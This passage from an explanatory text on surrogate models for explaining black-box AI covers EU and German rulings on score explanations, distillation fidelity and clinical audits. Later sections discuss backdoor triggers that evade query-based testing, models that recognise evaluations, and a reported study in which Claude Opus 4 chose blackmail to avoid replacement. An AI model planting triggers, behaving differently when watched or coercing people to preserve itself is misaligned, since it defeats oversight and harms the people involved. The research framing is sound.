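These students were all judging the same model. The researchers had told them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't help much. The reasons the students gave afterwards were mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

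Each group had about ten students, so one or two people could account for the difference between 70% and 88%, but not for the much larger difference between 9% and 88%. Only 16 of the 47 students claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, so practising judges might react differently.

A model that uses race may be less fair than one that doesn't, even if both give 98% of defendants the same result, because the differences in the other 2% could fall mostly on one group. The students evidently cared about what the model uses as well as what it decides, so a surrogate that leaves out race could still mislead them. US discrimination law also distinguishes treating people differently because of race from producing unequal results. A surrogate can provide evidence about results, but its fidelity alone can't show that race played no part in the treatment.

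People who want to hide a model's unfair behaviour can produce misleading explanations on purpose.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tried a remedy, letting the six remaining students explore several explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the idea is sensible because a reader who can ask for a breakdown by race no longer depends on someone else's choice of surrogate.

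### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has since answered part of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even indicated that her credit standing was very good.

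The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either.

The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that the person assessed must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. It might be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

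The judges weren't asked about surrogates, so whether one would satisfy them is a matter of interpretation. The words "actually applied" count against a surrogate that only matches the outputs. If the model uses missed payments, a tree that tests for late fees gives the applicant a false account of which data mattered, even if its fidelity is high. But the judges also ruled out the full formula, so a company has to simplify. A small tree that uses the model's real features, in roughly the way the model does, might be an acceptable simplification. The company would have to confirm this by examining the model, since the outputs can't establish it.

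The company does not need a surrogate to explain how different data would have changed the result. It can change the applicant's details, run its own model again, and report the new result.

The firm that calculates a score is well placed to do this, and may be the one required to. A December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, had already established that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In the bank example, the vendor would then probably owe applicants an explanation, and it has no need to treat its own model as a black box.

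Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles to SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data and can't refuse just by invoking trade secrecy. The ruling also makes it easier for consumers to show that a score led to a refusal. According to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026), this is presumed if a consumer shows that SCHUFA sent a company the score and that the company turned her down at around that time, though SCHUFA can try to rebut the presumption. The four claimants haven't won yet, because the lower court in Dresden must first establish how much the scores influenced particular contracts.

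By then SCHUFA had done roughly what Rudin recommends. In March 2026 it replaced a score based on about 250 attributes with one based on 12, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. The new score runs from 0 to 999 points, and consumers can recalculate it themselves.

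## Why deep networks are hard to explain by surrogate

SCHUFA could publish its new score because the score uses only twelve attributes, and each already has a name. A deep network (a neural network with many layers) usually has neither advantage. Its inputs may be pixels, sound or text, and it may have billions of weights. Most of the surrogates in earlier sections copied models trained on tables with a few dozen named features, so their good results don't carry over easily to deep networks.

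### Finding a vocabulary

A bank analyst can read a surrogate decision tree because every test is about something she understands, such as debt. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a tree fitted to them would contain tests such as "the red value at row 80, column 112 is above 0.43". Readers learn nothing from such a test, and if the camera moves slightly, the same pixel shows a different part of the scene. Text has the same problem, since a test of whether the twelfth word is "not" stops working when someone adds a word at the start.

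Surrogates therefore use coarser features, such as LIME's superpixels or whether a word appears anywhere in a prompt. But the network may not use those features. For example, no set of superpixels could explain the label given to the sepia-toned photographs.

A surrogate can also use concepts that people have named in advance. *ConceptDistil* (2022) trains a two-part surrogate of this kind for any black box. One part predicts which concepts are present in an input, and the other weights those concepts to reproduce the black box's score. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how much training favours matching the score over predicting the concepts correctly. At a low $\lambda$, the surrogate may match the black box poorly. Training for a closer match can make the surrogate worse at predicting concepts it had already learned correctly.

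This damage could be misleading. Suppose a fraud detector is stricter at night, but the list of concepts includes "unfamiliar device" and nothing about time. Training could improve the match by making the "unfamiliar device" output respond to night-time payments as well. Fidelity would rise, but the explanation would wrongly attribute the detector's night-time strictness to unfamiliar devices.

People often have a particular suspicion about a model, and testing it takes only one concept. Someone who thinks a wolf detector relies on snow can paste the same husky onto snow and onto grass and compare the scores. Low fidelity can also be a sign that the list of concepts lacks something important. Neither the test nor the fidelity score helps much when a concept nobody thought of is closely correlated with one on the list, as the opponent's paddle was with the ball in Pong.

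### Learning a mask with DAX

Distillation Aided Explainability (DAX) tries to explain images in finer detail than patches, using only queries. Bhattacharya, Poorjam and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach*, train two small neural networks for each image. One produces a mask $m$, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. The other, the student $s$, predicts the black box's score from the image multiplied by the mask. The training data are 6,000 copies of the image with random patches removed, together with the black box's score for each copy. In simplified form, the two networks minimise

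$$\sum_i \gamma_i\Big(f(x_i) - s\big(m(x_i)\odot x_i\big)\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i \lVert m(x_i)\rVert_1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and the weight $\gamma_i$ is larger for copies closer to the original. The second term penalises large masks, because otherwise the mask could be 1 everywhere and explain nothing. Versions that worked better replace this penalty with one that discourages the student from matching the black box when the mask is reversed.

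After training, DAX keeps the mask as the explanation and discards the student, the surrogate used to produce it. The student is itself a neural network, so people couldn't interpret it directly. *Opening the Black Box without Gradients*, a short account from the Indian Institute of Science, describes the method as finding which parts of the input are needed to preserve the decision. The journal version appeared in 2025.

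The queries to the black box still remove whole patches of the image. Two pixels in the same patch are always both present or both absent, so the black box's answers can't show which of them mattered. Bhattacharya and colleagues present the mask as precise to the pixel, but the queries don't fully support this, and any detail finer than a patch must come from the student and the mask network.

The main test of DAX compares each method's mask with a human outline of the object, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The best version of DAX scored 36.9% and LIME 29.2% on a convolutional network, a standard type for images, and 34.1% and 26.8% on a vision transformer. But a method can score well on this test by finding the object, whether or not the network used it. For the classifier that recognised wolves by snow, a correct explanation would highlight the snow and score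 close to zero.

A second test is more informative because it measures the black box itself. Bhattacharya and colleagues removed the regions that each method ranked highest and recorded how quickly the black box lost accuracy. On the convolutional network, the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 0.298 for DAX and 0.335 for LIME. DAX seems to be better than LIME at locating what matters in a picture, but it doesn't show what the network does with the region DAX highlights.

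### A tree for handwritten digits

Even with a suitable vocabulary, a surrogate can be too big to read or too small to match. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, tried to avoid both problems with a soft tree. At node $i$, the probability of going right is

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x\cdot w_i + b_i)\big),$$

where $w_i$ holds one weight per pixel, $b_i$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A larger $\beta$ makes the choice closer to all-or-nothing. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the ten digits, and the tree's answer comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach.

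Each test has one weight per pixel, so a reader can view it as a picture. One node in a small tree has to separate 3s from 8s, and its picture highlights the two places where extra ink would close a 3 into an 8. This addresses the vocabulary problem well, but it depends on the digits being centred and about the same size.

Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of the network's output probabilities and the true labels. They compared its accuracy with that of the network and of a similar tree trained only on true labels:

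| Data | Network | Tree distilled from network | Tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.21% | 96.76% | 94.45% |
| Capital letters, from numerical measurements | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 81.0% | 78.0% |

The distilled tree for digits closes about half the gap between the directly trained tree and the network. It still makes about four times as many mistakes as the network, 324 per 10,000 images compared with 79.

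By the bounds given earlier, these accuracies mean that the digit tree and its network agree on between 95.97% and 97.55% of inputs, which is respectable for digits. The network makes so few mistakes that the distilled tree could repeat all of them or none. For letters, the same calculation gives between 76.9% and 85.1%, so the tree disagrees with the networks on at least 14.9% of inputs.

The digit tree is also large. At depth 8 it has 255 tests with 785 numbers each, or about 200,000 numbers before counting the leaves. A reader can follow the eight pictures that lead to one answer, but not the whole tree. Frosst and Hinton write that the tree mimics the network's function but "works in a completely different way".

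### The exact tree inside a ReLU network

For ReLU networks, a common kind, a tree with perfect fidelity always exists. Each ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which sums are positive, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication and addition, so the network's output is a single weighted sum of its inputs.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

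$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_1 - h_2.$$

The equivalent tree first tests whether $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and then whether $x_1 > x_2$. It has four leaves:

| $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | $x_1 > x_2$ | Output at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | $0$ |
| No | Yes | $x_2 - x_1$ |
| Yes | No | $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$ |
| Yes | Yes | $x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$ |

Deeper networks work the same way. Once the tree has determined which first-layer units are on, each second-layer unit depends on a weighted sum of the original inputs, so it supplies another test. Each hidden unit adds one level to the tree, and $m$ units give up to $2^m$ leaves. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, notes that 64 first-layer units alone give $2^{64}$ branches, or about 18 billion billion. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence for feedforward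 networks.

On a small network, the exact tree is informative. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute $x^2$ for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. The units used a leaky variant of ReLU, for which the same argument works. The tree had 16 leaves, but many were unreachable because they required contradictory conditions, such as $x$ being both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Removing these left five. Above $x = 1$, the network computes $3.47x - 2.83$, so at $x = 10$ it returns about 32 instead of 100. A surrogate fitted to queries inside the training range could have missed this error, whereas the exact tree gives the network's formula for every input.

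Researchers have since made the conversion more practical. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) builds exact trees for networks that control machines. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues extended the theory to convolutional and recurrent networks and wrote a faster algorithm, though they say image tasks may still be too large for it. They concede that their trees, which test many features at once, may be too complex to understand, so they use each tree to calculate how much every feature contributes. This gives the reader a list of weights again. These weights improve on LIME's sampling because they come from the network's actual formula for each region, but the reader loses the sequence of tests that makes a small tree readable.

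All these conversions need the network's weights, so they aren't model induction. Like Vidal and colleagues' exact trees for forests, the exact copy can be too big to read, because a tree must represent every combination of units separately, while a network reuses the same units throughout. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses this property to represent large trees compactly, with a special kind of network in which $M$ units represent a tree of $2^M$ leaves, so twenty units are enough for about a million leaves.

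### How many pieces a network really has

The usual objection to these enormous numbers is that they are maximums. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proved that the largest possible number of regions, each with its own weighted sum, grows exponentially with a network's depth. Real networks may have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that before training, the average number of on/off patterns is at most about

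$$(\text{number of units})^{(\text{number of inputs})},$$

however many layers the network has. In their experiments the bound also described networks during training. With 100 units and two inputs, it allows about 10,000 patterns, compared with a conceivable $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$.

This reply is strong for networks with few inputs, such as a controller that reads four sensors, but it doesn't help with images. For a network with 100 units and the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit as input, the bound is $100^{784}$, far more than the $2^{100}$ patterns that 100 units could produce.

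A related result is more encouraging for local explanations. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units, at least before training. Someone with the network's weights could therefore list every region crossed as one image gradually changes into another, even though they could never list all the regions in the whole space.

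An analyst can't always tell in advance whether a network is simple. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that deciding whether a network with at least two hidden layers has more than $K$ linear regions is NP-hard, even for $K = 1$. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution and is nonzero in a small region if it has one. So even when the exact tree would collapse to a single leaf, no known method can always detect this quickly.

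Access to a network's internals makes it easier to find a small decision tree that matches the network, when one exists. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that converts networks into trees in polynomial time, faster than known methods that use only data or queries. The algorithm relies on an assumption about how the network represents the tree's intermediate steps (the paths that start at its root). It can't produce a small tree when the network's function requires a large one.

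### Familiar inputs and new ones

A simplified model can match a network almost perfectly on familiar inputs and then diverge from it on new ones. Dan Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep, to predict which type should close next.

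Friedman and colleagues then simplified the lists of numbers that a transformer compares to decide which earlier symbols to use. They either reduced the lists to a few dimensions or replaced each list with the nearest of a few typical ones. With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original network's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original network was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

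The simplified model seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was usually enough on familiar patterns. Another simplification, however, slightly outperformed the original on brackets nested more than ten deep. In that version, Friedman and colleagues made the network use only the earlier symbol it ranked highest. Someone studying it would have overestimated the original's performance on those brackets.

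They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case involved a component that helps copy a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. However, they found no clear gap on Java code that was more deeply nested than the training code.

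These simplified models kept most of the original model's weights, so a tree fitted only to its outputs would probably diverge from it at least as much. Someone with query access can also use the black box to label unfamiliar inputs, such as deeply nested brackets or PHP programs, and add them to the surrogate's training data. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including such data might reduce some of the gaps. But this requires guessing how future inputs will differ, and people often want an explanation because they can't predict those differences.

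### When a student can't match its teacher

A surrogate can have poor fidelity even when it is complex enough to match the original model. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained student networks to imitate teacher networks with exactly the same architecture. A perfect copy was possible because the student could have the same weights as the teacher.

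On the easy problem of classifying handwritten digits, a small student network given enough examples agreed with its teacher more than 99% of the time. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a student with the same 20-layer architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only about 77% of test images. Even on the training images, agreement was only 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

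To find the cause, Stanton and colleagues started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mix, training settled on a poor solution. At 37.5%, the student's agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100%. The student was therefore able to represent the teacher, but training from the more random starting points didn't reach the right weights.

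More queries improved agreement on new images but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the data it was learning from. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many ways of altering the training images brought test agreement to 86%.

Stanton and colleagues also used a control that would improve many studies of surrogates. For each student, they trained a second student to imitate a different teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the first student did, so much of the agreement came from all the networks classifying the same easy images correctly. An analyst could use the same control by checking whether her tree matches the vendor's model any better than a tree fitted to some other good credit model does.

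A small tree learns by a different procedure, so it may not get stuck in the same way. The results apply more directly to soft trees and to students like DAX's. They also make low fidelity harder to interpret, because an investigator can't tell from the fidelity score alone whether no good surrogate exists or training failed to find one.

In later work, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students never reached 100% fidelity to their teachers, although those that came closer tended to gain more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation made students' answers more like their teachers', but that this similarity was only weakly related to how well the students performed. A small language model that performs well enough to replace a large one can therefore still be a poor guide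 to what the large one would write.

That paper treats its measure as a sign that the two models reason similarly. This seems too generous, because the measure compares only the wording of their responses or numerical summaries of what the responses mean.

### One setting in a million

Suppose a black box behaves normally except when 20 true-or-false inputs take one particular combination of values. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. The chance that 100,000 random queries include the right one is

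$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{2^{20}}\Big)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.091,$$

or about 9%. A surrogate that always predicts normal behaviour has a fidelity of 99.9999%, so nothing in the usual measures would reveal the problem. With 40 such inputs the chance falls to about 1 in 11 million.

A single sample of the combination wouldn't be enough to describe it. A tree can separate that sample from 100,000 others with about 17 tests. If it stopped there, it would leave three inputs untested and predict the abnormal behaviour for eight combinations, only one of which is correct.

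Queries don't have to be random. If the black box returns a score that rises slightly with each correct value, an investigator can start from any combination, flip the inputs one at a time, and find the correct combination in 21 queries. But if the output changes only when all 20 values are right, earlier answers only rule out combinations already tried. Avoiding those repeats raises the chance of finding the correct combination within 100,000 queries from 9.1% to just 9.5%.

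The best reply is that real triggers are usually meaningful. If a coding model inserts a security flaw whenever the prompt gives the year as 2027, an investigator who thinks of changing the year will discover this after a few queries. But someone who plants a trigger on purpose can choose a meaningless phrase, which an investigator is unlikely to guess. Three tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form $10^{15}$ phrases. Searching a network's internals can help here too, as it did with Weiss and colleagues' email network.

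### Models that recognise a test

A black box that behaves differently when it is being tested is a worse case for model induction than one with ordinary rare behaviour. Rare behaviour is hard to sample, but here testing also makes the behaviour less likely to appear.

Current language models can often tell when they are being evaluated. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling them apart, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. People scored 0.92.

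Models can also behave very differently when they say a situation is real than when they say it is a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version, the prompt told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test. This is a correlation, since the model's statement might follow from what it was already going to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless treats the problem as general and warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from deployment.

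If a model refused dangerous requests in every recognisable test but complied in real use, a surrogate fitted to test queries would predict refusal everywhere. It could have perfect fidelity on new tests and still be wrong about every real dangerous request. Using recorded real requests as queries would help because they look like real use, but they can't cover situations that haven't happened yet, which are often the ones that matter for dangerous behaviour.

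### Replacing a network's parts

Researchers with access to a network's internals can build a readable model that imitates the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. The best-known example is *Circuit Tracing*, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. Transformers alternate between attention, which moves information between words, and blocks of units that process it. Ameisen and colleagues trained a large set of new units, called features, to reproduce those blocks' outputs. Only a few features are active at a time, and a researcher can often label one by looking at the texts that activate it.

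A replacement model uses the features in place of the blocks. To explain the original network's output on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues keep its attention patterns fixed and add terms that correct the features' errors, so that the replacement model's output matches the original exactly on that prompt. They then draw a graph of which features affected which others in producing the output.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between Dallas and Austin, but this is only a hypothesis, since the new features might reach the answer differently from the original units. In a test on the original network, replacing the activity for Texas with the activity for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". Someone who can only query the model can change "Dallas" in the prompt,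 but can't change an intermediate step while keeping the prompt the same.

The method can also distinguish between procedures that give the same answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. A surrogate fitted to addition problems and their answers could have used either procedure, and a surrogate fitted to the model's explanation would have used the wrong one.

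Intervening on a model's internals has also helped against test recognition. For the 2025 system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test. Misaligned behaviour then became more common in some tests. Suppressing this activity may have had other effects, but no choice of queries could have provided the same evidence.

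Replacement models leave much unexplained. Without the correction terms, the largest replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The correction terms restore the original's answer for a single prompt, but they don't show how the original computed what the replacement missed. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it also doesn't explain why the network attended to particular words. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

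Replacement models have some of the same problems as surrogates. People still have to name the features, and a name based on a few dozen texts may be wrong. The features are learned from a sample of text, so Friedman and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar inputs applies to them too. Each graph covers only one prompt, so it can't show a trigger that is absent from that prompt.

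## What surrogates have helped people to find and understand

A surrogate can be useful even if it doesn't show how the black box computes its answers. It may help people find faults in the black box, or predict its answers and judge when to rely on it. Anyone who can query the black box can confirm a suspected fault, but only experiments with people can show whether a surrogate improved their understanding.

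### Nail fungus and diabetes

Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, and noticed an odd branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol. Among these patients, the tree predicted low risk for those who also had any of several apparently unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and high risk for the rest.

A physician said that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that they might predict it because patients who have them have probably seen a doctor in the past year. A doctor treating a nail infection, for example, may also have advised the patient on her diabetes risk, while a patient who hasn't seen a doctor may not know she is at risk. The records are consistent with this explanation, since among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no earlier visits had a significantly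 higher risk than those with one. A hospital that relied on the forest might therefore stop preventive care for patients whose risk is low only because they receive it.

None of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features, so a ranking of features would not have revealed the problem. Abdominal pain, for example, had a correlation of 0.008 with high risk across all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

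Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was present in the forest and in the data. This check was necessary because the tests in such trees often change from run to run. The data support the physician's explanation but don't prove it. The forest was also a weak predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the true diagnoses, so it isn't surprising that it had learned something strange.

Their cart-pole tree exposed a simpler fault. It tested the cart's position, which shouldn't affect which way to push the cart. The simulation always started from about the same place, which made position and velocity highly correlated, so the policy could use either. The policy also treated left and right differently, probably because the pole usually began by falling to the left. A different starting position could make such a policy fail.

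Extracted trees can also show that two data sets record the same thing differently, which is useful to know when moving a model from one to the other. At the first healthcare provider, 30% of patients had the code for unspecified high cholesterol and 2% had the code for a mixed type. At a second provider, 18% had the unspecified code and 19% had the mixed code.

### Comparing risk scores with outcomes

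An investigator who can't query a black box can still look for faults in it if she has its recorded scores and the real outcomes. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) fits two additive models to the same people using the same features. One predicts the black box's risk scores and the other predicts the real outcomes. Subtracting the second model's curves from the first's shows where the black box assigns more or less risk than the outcomes justify.

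For example, renting a home might add 0.5 to an applicant's risk in the copy of the vendor's model, but only 0.2 in the model of actual defaults. The vendor's model would then seem to penalise renters too heavily. The comparison needs a common scale, so Tan and colleagues use log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$. If a score isn't linear in the log-odds of the outcome, they transform it to make it linear.

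Researchers tested explainable copies of two scores whose inputs were known. A score for New York police stops gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in clothing. The copy recovered these three weights and gave every other feature a weight of 0. For a Chicago Police score that predicts involvement in shootings, the copy used the eight features that the police said they had used. It gave no importance to the eight they said they hadn't used, which included race and sex.

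COMPAS was harder to copy. The two models agreed about the effect of prior offences, but the copy assigned more risk to Black defendants and to women, and less to white defendants, than the recorded outcomes supported. Tan and colleagues add that the outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination. The copy's typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better, which suggests that the data lacked something COMPAS uses.

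Tan and colleagues devised a test for whether the data lack a fact that affects both the score and the outcome. If such a fact is missing, the model that copies the score and the model that predicts the outcome should tend to make large errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the 95% interval for the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores they audited, the correlation was close to 0. Too little data seems a less likely cause of the copy's errors, because adding 3,000 people to its training data only reduced its error from 2.00 to 1.98.

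The missing data weaken the finding about race. If COMPAS uses answers about work or education that are correlated with race, the copy may attribute their effect to race. The copy does avoid the mistake Rudin suspected in ProPublica's analysis, which was to treat the effect of age as a straight line, because an additive model can fit a curve. Tan and colleagues list several possible causes for each difference they found and say further testing is needed to choose between them.

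The fourth score came from Lending Club, an online lender. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. The copy of Lending Club's score showed a much smaller change, perhaps because the company was slow to update its model. An auditor who set out to check only for racial bias would have missed this.

### Stroke models with planted flaws

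These audits show that surrogates can find faults, but not how many they miss. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted the faults themselves, so they knew what there was to find. They had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, write a surrogate for each clinical model and list that model's problems.

The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 facts about each of 19,435 patients when they joined. Liu and Yang trained models on the 11,749 patients who joined earlier and kept the other 7,686 for testing. They used logistic regression, an additive model with some pairwise interactions (an "explainable boosting machine"), boosted trees and a small neural network. They trained one clean model of each kind for each of two outcomes at six months, death and "death or dependency", making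 eight in total.

They then made three flawed copies of each clean model. In one, they subtracted 1 from the log-odds for a subgroup, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%. In another, they added or subtracted 1 above an arbitrary cut point, such as a blood pressure of 159. In the third, they reversed a known risk factor with the formula

$$f'(x) = f(x) - 2\big(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $f$ is the clean model's log-odds and $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient without the risk factor. If drowsiness adds 0.8 in the clean model, the formula subtracts 1.6, so drowsiness now lowers the log-odds by 0.8.

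GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, without knowing which ones had flaws. It could write code and query the model, but it couldn't see the weights or any files. Liu and Yang made sure error messages didn't reveal the planted layer, and later checked every call for attempts to look inside the tool. They found none in the query-only runs. They fixed the rules for judging answers before the first run, and a program applied them. A typical run took 16 minutes.

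GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were weighted sums of single inputs, products of two inputs, and hinges of the form $\max(x - k, 0)$, which are 0 up to $k$ and then rise in a straight line. On the test patients, they matched the models' log-odds with a mean R-squared of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for surrogates that an analyst fitted by least squares. The neural networks were the hardest to match, with means of 0.941 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.925 for the analyst. Showing GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two clean networks raised its mean only from 0.947 to 0.951. These networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units, so seeing the weights could still help with a large network.

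High fidelity alone wouldn't have exposed the flaws. Suppose a model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a flaw lowers them by 1 for a tenth of patients. A surrogate could match the model in every other respect but lower every patient's log-odds by 0.1 instead. It would leave a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 unexplained out of 2.25, so its R-squared would still be 0.96.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs:

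| Planted flaw | Runs in which GPT-6 Astra found it | Models in which the script found it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Risk factor reversed | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Arbitrary step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversal. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so this was effectively a test on 24 models, and the 95% interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%.

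The last column is for a conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison. It also worked only from queries, and it found all 24 flaws. The comparison favours this program, because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but its prompt described the same three kinds of flaw, so nobody yet knows how well it would do with a kind that the prompt doesn't describe. The flaws were also fairly easy to reach with queries. Even the rarest changed the predictions for about 1% of patients, so it was much easier to hit than a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs.

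### False alarms and false discoveries

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports against criteria that Liu and Yang had set in advance. A reported step, for example, passed only if the model's average prediction jumped by at least 0.25 in log-odds at that point. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 655 (60%) did.

Most of the 655 failed reports described something real. Liu and Yang went back to the models and found that 412 of the reports described effects that were present but smaller than 0.25. Another 79 were true for at least 5% of patients, though not on average. They couldn't find the effects described in the remaining 164, which make up 15% of all the checkable reports. They chose these categories after seeing the results, so the breakdown is less reliable than the 60% failure rate.

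GPT-6 Astra listed about 20 problems per run for boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, which predict in steps by design, compared with 1.5 for logistic regression. A clinician probably wouldn't want to read about every small step.

The order of the list helped on the flawed models, where the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. It helped much less on the clean models. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The first problem passed the check in only 6 of those 21 runs, and in 11 it wasn't in the model at all. Users don't know in advance whether their model is flawed, so they can't rely on the first item. Liu and Yang recommend having a program test each report on the black box before a person reads it, which requires only queries and no patient outcomes.

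Each run also listed relationships in the model that a doctor wouldn't expect. Liu and Yang tested whether those from the clean models held in the later patients, and compared them with candidates from a regression scan of the training data, from the models' own strongest interactions, and from random pairs of inputs:

| Source | Proposed | Held in later patients | Passed a check on the training data | Of those, held in later patients |
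|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 103 | 33% |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28% | 82 | 30% |
| Models' strongest interactions | 348 | 10% | 79 | 23% |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 17 | 12% |

The scan's first figure is inflated because its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. After the check on the training data, the scan and GPT-6 Astra did about equally well. Counted once per outcome, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's relationships survived both tests, and the scan had also found 16 of them. Using a language model to read the models therefore added three relationships to those an ordinary regression would have found. A faithful surrogate reproduces the noise that a flexible model learns as well as the real patterns.

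### Reading a formula with 128 terms

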